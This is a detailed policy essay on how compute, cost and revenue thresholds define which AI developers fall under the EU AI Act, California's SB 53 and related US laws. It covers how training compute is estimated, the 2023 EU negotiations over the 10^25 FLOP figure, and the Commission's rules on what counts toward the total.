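# Compute, cost and revenue thresholds in frontier AI law: how they were fought over and whom they cover

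## What a coverage threshold is and how one is calculated

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on these models that has applied since August 2025. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 came next, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal law. Most of the duties in these laws concern severe harm. Developers have to write safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Legislators want these duties to apply to a few companies, and not to the many firms, universities and hobbyists that also train models. They usually separate the two groups with a coverage threshold, which is a number such as an amount of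 computation, the money spent on training or a company's yearly revenue.

### Why legislators want a number

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a fixed value of some measurable quantity under closer scrutiny. California's governor requested the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Thresholds are common in regulation, and the report cites examples from other fields. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping, and under banking law the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets.

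A legislature could name the companies instead of setting a threshold, but the list would go out of date with the first new entrant. It could also write a verbal standard, such as "models capable of causing a catastrophe", but then no developer would know in advance whether its model met the description. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) argue that counting training operations measures the wrong thing, but even they want some kind of bright line, because a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

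The choice of quantity depends partly on when it can be measured. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate computation before training, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and learn how many people use it only after release. A duty to protect a model from theft during training is of little use if the developer discovers after release that the duty applied. It also matters whether outsiders can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance".

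### Three tests, and the words that join them

A compute test counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and SB 53 at 10^26. A cost test uses the market price of that computation, for which SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million. A revenue test measures how much the developer takes in each year. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

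Drafters can join tests with "and", which narrows coverage, or with "or", which widens it. How much the choice matters depends on computing prices. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at roughly $70 million, on the admittedly optimistic assumption that a developer can rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A law that requires both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs would therefore miss every model between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, while a law that requires either one would cover all of those models, and its cost test would add no others.

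The gap between the compute and cost thresholds also changes as computation gets cheaper, even if legislators don't amend the law. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. After one doubling, $100 million pays for about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so a law that requires a model to exceed both thresholds would exempt models up to that amount of compute.

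According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's summary, New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, applied to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP of training and had a compute cost above $100 million, or that were distilled from such models (distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's language.

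SB 53 applies its compute and revenue tests in tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has certain duties regardless of revenue. A frontier developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

Compute and cost tests apply to models, while a revenue test applies to companies. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic company measures such as head count, since a small firm can build a hugely influential model (their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and an established corporation that is merely trying out AI could be regulated. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because revenue matters only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold, but not the first, because a laboratory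 with an enormous model and little income stays in the lighter tier. Model-based tests have a different problem, because developers now update their models so often that it can be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

### Fixed triggers and presumptions

Under SB 53, any developer that crosses the compute threshold is a frontier developer, even if it can show that its model is harmless.

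Under the AI Act, by contrast, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption, which holds unless the provider shows that it does not fit the case. Under Article 51, the model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk", the Act's label for models whose providers have extra duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may then argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also place a model in this class without relying on the compute threshold, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users.

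A fixed trigger is easy to apply and predict. With a presumption, people still have some of the argument about capabilities that the number was meant to avoid, but only over models near or above the line. Heim and Koessler favour a presumption. They think compute should be an "initial filter" that picks out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safety measures the developer must take.

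### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute on paper. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For every token, the model first makes a forward pass to compute a prediction, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*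 (2020), explains that the backward pass takes twice as many because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate values, each of which takes about as much work as the forward pass. The estimate ignores attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which typically made up less than a tenth of the total in the models OpenAI analysed.

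The rule is still in use. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, derives the same factor of 6 from the same two passes, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the rule as "the standard approximation".

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta's researchers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it has 405 billion parameters and that they trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

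6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 needs one more step. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its designers divided much of it into many small subnetworks and that each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek gives the figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024): 671 billion parameters in all, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. Idle parameters do no arithmetic, so only the active ones belong in the sum:

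6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 percent of California's. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the AI Act's presumption applied. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting only active parameters, and ÜberWeb follows the same convention.

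A second method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed the chips actually achieved, typically between 20 and 60 percent. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. If DeepSeek's H800 chips are as fast as the closely related H100, this is about a third of their peak at the usual 16-bit precision, which is within the typical range. But DeepSeek did much of its training at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high and the share falls to about a sixth. An auditor who had only the chip-hours would therefore need to know the precision, and would still have to guess the share of peak speed achieved.

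Even so, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and does not require developers to disclose a model's design or dataset size. They report that the two methods generally agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when the analyst must guess some inputs. For Llama 3.1 405B, their detailed calculation, which includes attention, gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent from the simple formula.

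Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, because the compute behind leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, which makes a factor of two equal to six months of growth. This seems right for the frontier as a whole. But the method can matter to a developer whose model comes out at 0.8 × 10^26 by one method and 1.2 × 10^26 by the other, because it decides whether the model crosses a threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

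### Fine-tuning, distillation and inference

The formula describes one long training run on a large amount of text, usually called pre-training. Developers also do much more to a model, and some of that work improves it far out of proportion to the compute it adds.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that it usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The share was lower for DeepSeek-V3, where all training after the main run and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. Yet fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A gain equivalent to five times the compute would make a model the size of Llama 3.1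 405B as capable as one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold, but would barely raise its actual compute total.

Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should count only pre-training compute and allow for later gains when they set the threshold, because many downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring every version would be unworkable. A year later, Heim, Erben and colleagues instead recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They remark that they would probably have recommended something else a year earlier, before the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

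Distillation raises the question of which model's training compute to count. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into DeepSeek-V3, so part of V3's ability comes from compute used to train another model. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher model performs while helping to train the student, but not those used to train the teacher. Under that rule, a developer can give a new model much of a very large model's ability and still report a modest total.

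Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models perform better when they use more of it, but training compute totals don't include it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore stays under California's threshold no matter how much compute it uses to answer each question.

Cost tests have the same boundary problem, because legislators must decide whether to count earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded both.

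### The two errors

Any coverage threshold can be over-inclusive, catching models that pose no serious danger, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous models that the law was meant to regulate. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" because developers pay for audits and reports on models with no catastrophic potential, and argues that it makes a regime meant for exceptional cases lose its focus.

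A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. To reduce both errors, a legislature needs a better measure or a second step after applying the threshold. The AI Act has a second step for each error. A provider can have a harmless model released through a rebuttal, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold missed. SB 53 has no equivalent for individual cases.

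Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn hold that compute thresholds will always cover some models that pose little risk and miss some dangerous ones. Strictly speaking, they are surely right, since even Heim and Koessler, who defend such thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The two pairs disagree about how much these errors matter. If crossing a threshold means notifying a regulator and running tests, a false alarm imposes a fairly small burden. The burden grows with the duties, which is why Heim and Koessler want stricter requirements to come with higher thresholds. How well compute tracks danger is an empirical question with its own literature.

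Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold, and that the resulting models will be worse and more error-prone than necessary. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute without changing its methods also gives up capability, and so lowers the risk the law targets. This answer is weaker where the developer can recover the lost capability through distillation or inference.

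### Executive Order 14110

The figure of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in an official instrument on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their planned and ongoing training to the government, along with how they protected the finished models from theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

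Biden told the Secretary to define which models fell under the requirement and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the requirement applied to models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. They doubted whether a compute threshold suited such tools at all.

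The order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Readers easily confuse this figure with the earlier ones, but it is a speed, whereas 10^26 is a total number of operations. A cluster of that capacity, running without pause at its full theoretical speed, would take a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, or roughly three to eight weeks at realistic efficiency.

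No known model had crossed the general threshold when Biden signed the order, and as late as July 2024 no developer had officially reported one. President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, in January 2025. The following month Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which the Center for Data Innovation identifies as the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. The order's stopgap number later became the compute test in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the House draft.

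## Training compute alone: how the EU arrived at 10^25 FLOP

Less than six weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, negotiators in Brussels agreed on a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, one-tenth of the order's. They did not add a cost or revenue test.

There is a good argument for using training compute alone. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a regulator can attach duties to a model that does not yet exist. The figure is also harder to dispute than the alternatives. In 2023 nobody had an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. Even Google, which wanted the EU to rely on performance tests, conceded in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that such tests were not yet common or well defined. A law based on them would leave the newest models, which people understand least, unregulated until the tests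 were ready.

The case for a low threshold depends on how much it costs to regulate a model that turns out to be harmless. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the heaviest duties then under discussion at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, for models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The group, a non-profit that favoured strict rules, recommended binding requirements at 10^24. If regulating a harmless model costs its developer about one percent of that investment, while missing a dangerous one leaves it with no safety duties, it makes sense to set the threshold low enough to cover some harmless models. A threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3, for example, which was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the EU's threshold. The cost estimate is the weak point of this argument, because one percent of the investment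 in a start-up's only model may hurt more than the same share of a Google project.

EU lawmakers added a compute threshold to the AI Act only after two years of drafts without one, and they did so largely to settle a dispute.

### Drafts without a number, 2021 to June 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few, placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones in fields such as employment and policing, and leaving most of the rest alone. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) says the Commission mostly had in mind models built for one task, and expected that whoever built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from its suppliers.

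The member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates every six months, and three presidencies in a row rewrote the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI. Slovenia's draft excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone put it to a regulated use. France's extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk settings. The Czech version, which the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, left the details to the Commission. Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided the Czech rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

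Parliament was slower, so it had time to react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat text generators like ChatGPT as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the lobbying. The group campaigns against corporate influence. The negotiators then switched to separate duties for "foundation models". A Parliament draft of 14 April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, placed these in a new Article 28b. Every provider of a foundation model, including providers of open-source models, would have to analyse and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and register the model in an EU database.

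The April draft also had the beginnings of a compute test. It defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", and required a planned AI Office to specify that threshold and keep a record of known runs. The drafters gave no figure and attached no extra duty to crossing the threshold. When Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, Article 28b applied to all foundation models, so it covered a start-up with one small model as well as Google.

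### Three tiers and their opponents

The final bargaining took place in "trilogues", closed meetings between Parliament, Council and Commission. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a plan with three tiers for the meeting of 24 October 2023. All foundation models would have some transparency duties. "Very capable" models, identified by training compute, would also face outside testing. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many business or consumer users. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported a threshold of 45 million users, the number the EU's Digital Services Act uses to define very large online platforms. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Future Society estimate that about ten providers would have been in the "very capable" tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

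Google asked governments to reject the tier for widely used systems and called every proposed measure of size unsuitable. It wrote that more compute goes with more capability only if the model's design, training method and data stay the same. It also argued that user numbers are known only after release, and that a model with few users can do great damage if those users run critical services. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, and wanted voluntary codes to settle the details.

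In September, Microsoft (2023) welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it also asked for the independent experts to be removed. In a paper dated 13 October, which the group obtained through a freedom of information request, Microsoft asked that the Act cover only the most capable models. The press first reported the tiered plan on 17 October, so Corporate Europe Observatory infers, plausibly, that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

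The German start-up Aleph Alpha objected to the compute test itself in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a European AI Forum statement that it signed with two other companies and that was issued on the day of the October trilogue. The signatories denied that the number of training operations correlates with capability at all, a stronger claim than Google made, and they mistook FLOP for a measure of speed. They wanted different rules for open and closed models. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. A developer that kept its model closed, such as OpenAI, would need outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards, however little compute it used.

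The French start-up Mistral, founded in May 2023, complained mainly about the burden of compliance. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that Parliament's rules amounted to a ban on European large language models. He also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted duties on foundation models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Small firms that build on other companies' models have an interest in such duties because they may otherwise have to answer for flaws they cannot inspect.

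The negotiators who accepted tiers still disagreed about who should set the criteria for the top tier. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the presidency's draft of 5 November gave the Commission 18 months after the law took effect to choose them. Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Benifei and Tudorache drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November.

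### The French, German and Italian paper

That week the talks broke down over whether to have binding rules at all. On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, France, Germany and Italy came out against regulating foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which the press obtained ten days later. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications. They also rejected what they called "un-tested norms", as TechInformed reported from Reuters. In place of legal duties, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a technical data sheet for each model with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional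 negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, and a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The plan did not need a threshold because it would not have imposed heavy duties on any developer.

It is unclear how far Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced the governments' change of position. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that the governments changed position under pressure from their national AI companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory gives a similar account. The companies' public positions and Cédric O's ties to Mistral are on record, and the governments' arguments closely resemble those of the start-ups. But France and Germany had their own reasons for wanting a domestic AI industry. The German economy minister,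 Robert Habeck, told diplomats and industry representatives that Europe's future competitiveness depended on it. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. These figures show unequal access but not that any particular request changed the text, and the Commission went on to defend binding rules against the three governments.

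### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise. It kept two tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and introduced extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which regulators would at first measure by computing power. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for the technology industry, replied that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". Stanford CRFM thought impact could be measured and proposed to define the top tier by a model's demonstrated effect on society, using figures such as the number of paying customers, downstream applications or queries. It wanted the AI Office to set the exact threshold.

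The first full text with a number is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to member states' ambassadors on 28 November. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and to have a significant impact on the EU market once its provider had made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting either threshold was enough.

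Kutterer traces the higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, to a prominent July 2023 paper on frontier models, which offered it as an example of a simple rule for identifying models with potentially dangerous capabilities. No known model had yet reached 10^26, so at first the presidency's compute presumption would have covered no models, and only the user presumption would have had any effect. The user presumption could have covered OpenAI through its business customers, but also a small European model that sold well.

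The final trilogue opened on 6 December. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the text under discussion that day, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and removed the presumption based on business users from the article. The drafters seem to have been in a hurry, because they left in a cross-reference to the deleted paragraph. They gave no reason in the text for the new figure. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, but does not say who argued for which.

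The line also became more important during those eight days, because developers gained more from staying below it. The November text required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The December text required this only of providers of models with systemic risk, and added requirements for them to conduct adversarial testing and report energy use.

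Both changes to the criteria moved coverage away from popular models built with little compute and towards the most expensive ones. That suited European start-ups selling to businesses, but no document discussed here contains evidence that they brought the changes about. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for lighter duties or a different test, and Aleph Alpha had rejected compute thresholds of any size.

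The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after 37 hours of talks by the count of Thierry Breton, the Commissioner in charge of the file (*The European AI Act is here!*, 2023). The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), describes the tiers as a compromise between Parliament, which wanted equal duties for all foundation models, and the governments that wanted none. A high compute threshold probably made the compromise easier, because Parliament could have its binding rules while the serious ones applied to very few companies. The next day, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the duties "fairly comprehensive and good" but thought the threshold too high. He had earlier proposed three layers of rules for such models (Hacker, 2023).

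### How the final rule works

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) sets the bar for high-impact capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, so the bar rises whenever someone releases a better one.

Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Commission guidelines set out what counts towards the compute total, and the Commission can also amend the threshold.

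Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP. A provider planning a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B knows this from the start, so it cannot wait for the training run to finish. With the notification, it may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models in this class.

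Kutterer compares this to the Digital Markets Act, which lets large platforms contest their designation as "gatekeepers" before the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform has to go to court. She suggests that legislators allowed a rebuttal because so little was known about which risks such models pose.

The Act is clearer about the procedure than about what a provider has to prove. The Center for Data Innovation reads the rebuttal as a chance to show that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Article 52 refers to systemic risk, not relative capability, but the definitions connect the two. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities cannot pose it. On this reading, the rebuttal should get easier as a model ages, since a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was at the frontier in 2023 falls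 far behind it a few years later. Kutterer finds the definitions circular and expected providers to use their right to object often. She also asks why a known danger of smaller models should fall outside the definition if it later grows to affect society as a whole.

Below 10^25, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

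- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or related figures such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users

The final text keeps the November draft's threshold of 10,000 business users. A model with that many is presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach. In the presidency's text, this put the model in the systemic-risk class automatically, but now the Commission must decide whether it belongs there. Recital 111, which *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes, supports a broad use of this power, since it treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.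 A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Training compute is the only automatic test in the Act, but the Commission can also designate a model that doesn't meet it. This second route matters less than it may seem, because developers can only guess whether the Commission will designate a model, whereas they can calculate whether it is above 10^25 FLOP.

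### Who was over the line

Hacker believed that when the negotiators reached a deal, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He had to rely on outside estimates because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. The Commission was not certain either. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a press report from the following days, said that officials declined to confirm whether GPT-4 or Gemini was covered and that companies would have to work out their own totals. The officials had picked a figure they thought would capture frontier models.

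GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT's first models descended, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That works out to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a thirtieth of the threshold.

Mistral also fell below the threshold. The only model it had released before the final trilogue, Mistral 7B, has about 7 billion parameters. By the standard formula, Mistral would have had to train it on some 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, about fifteen times as many as Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B. To reach 10^21, the bottom of the range that negotiators discussed, it would have needed only 24 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. Mistral had also released the model under an open licence, and the final Act exempts such models from most of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under Parliament's June position, Mistral would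 have had all the duties in Article 28b.

France kept resisting after the deal. In January 2024 its government was considering whether it could assemble a blocking minority to win concessions on these rules, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. No blocking minority formed, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text with the 10^25 FLOP threshold in place. Parliament voted for it on 13 March, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

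On 26 February Mistral released a much larger model, Mistral Large, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It disclosed neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders could not calculate whether the company that had fought the rules hardest was now subject to the strictest of them. The partnership also revived an argument about whose interests the campaign for a European champion had served. Corporate Europe Observatory had pointed out in November that Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was a major investor. But Mistral had its own reasons to lobby, since a young firm that intends to build frontier models has an interest in light duties above the threshold even while all its models are below it, and none of this shows that it lobbied on behalf of an American company.

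Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force. The training compute it published for the model was well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the Act's presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission has since estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and says that a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

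## What the European Commission counts toward its thresholds

Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text used to train it, so anyone can compare that model with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Other cases are harder to judge. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and Recital 111 gives only three examples of what to include: pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Legislators also gave no compute figure for the lower boundary, above which a model is "general-purpose" and its provider has basic duties, and they did not settle when a company that alters another developer's model takes on duties of its own.

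The Commission filled these gaps in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. In April, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had released a draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). Several numbers changed between April and July, mostly in developers' favour.

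### The lower line

Under the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should qualify, but it does not define "large". The AI Office replaced both quantities with training compute, which combines them. In April it proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. In July the Commission raised the figure to 10^23 and changed the qualifying outputs to language (text or speech), or images or video made from text prompts.

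Both figures were based on how much compute developers had used for models with around a billion parameters. The April sample had four models, ranging from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later said this sample included research models from non-commercial groups, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The July sample had eight models, seven of them at or above 10^23.

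The tenfold rise in the threshold took developers of models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP out of scope, many of them presumably academic groups and research non-profits. For example, a language model in the April sample has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But the Commission's explanation does not fit every case. A model trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP also fell below the new threshold, though it has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in Recital 98. The Commission kept it in its July sample. Another model in that sample has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

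The Commission can accept such mismatches because it treats the threshold as an "indicative criterion". A model above 10^23 FLOP is excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually general model below the threshold can be included.

This threshold is far below the frontier. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained with about three times as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Their providers need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the Commission's strict reading, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover a model whose licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement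 above a certain number of users.

### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they must generally count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that updates parameters | Yes |
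| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer merges or builds into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | No |
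| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | No |

Synthetic data can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, comfortably below the threshold. Now suppose that 500 billion of those tokens came from Llama 3.1 405B, and that the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens Llama produced. Generating text takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token:

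2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 4.05 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is now about 1.04 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total for the same model would fall back to 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. But a developer slightly above the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

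In their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, Erben and colleagues recommended leaving all reusable synthetic data, public or private, out of the count. They argued that any developer can train on such data, as on text written by people, and that an auditor cannot easily tell which model produced it. They conceded that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital for private data.

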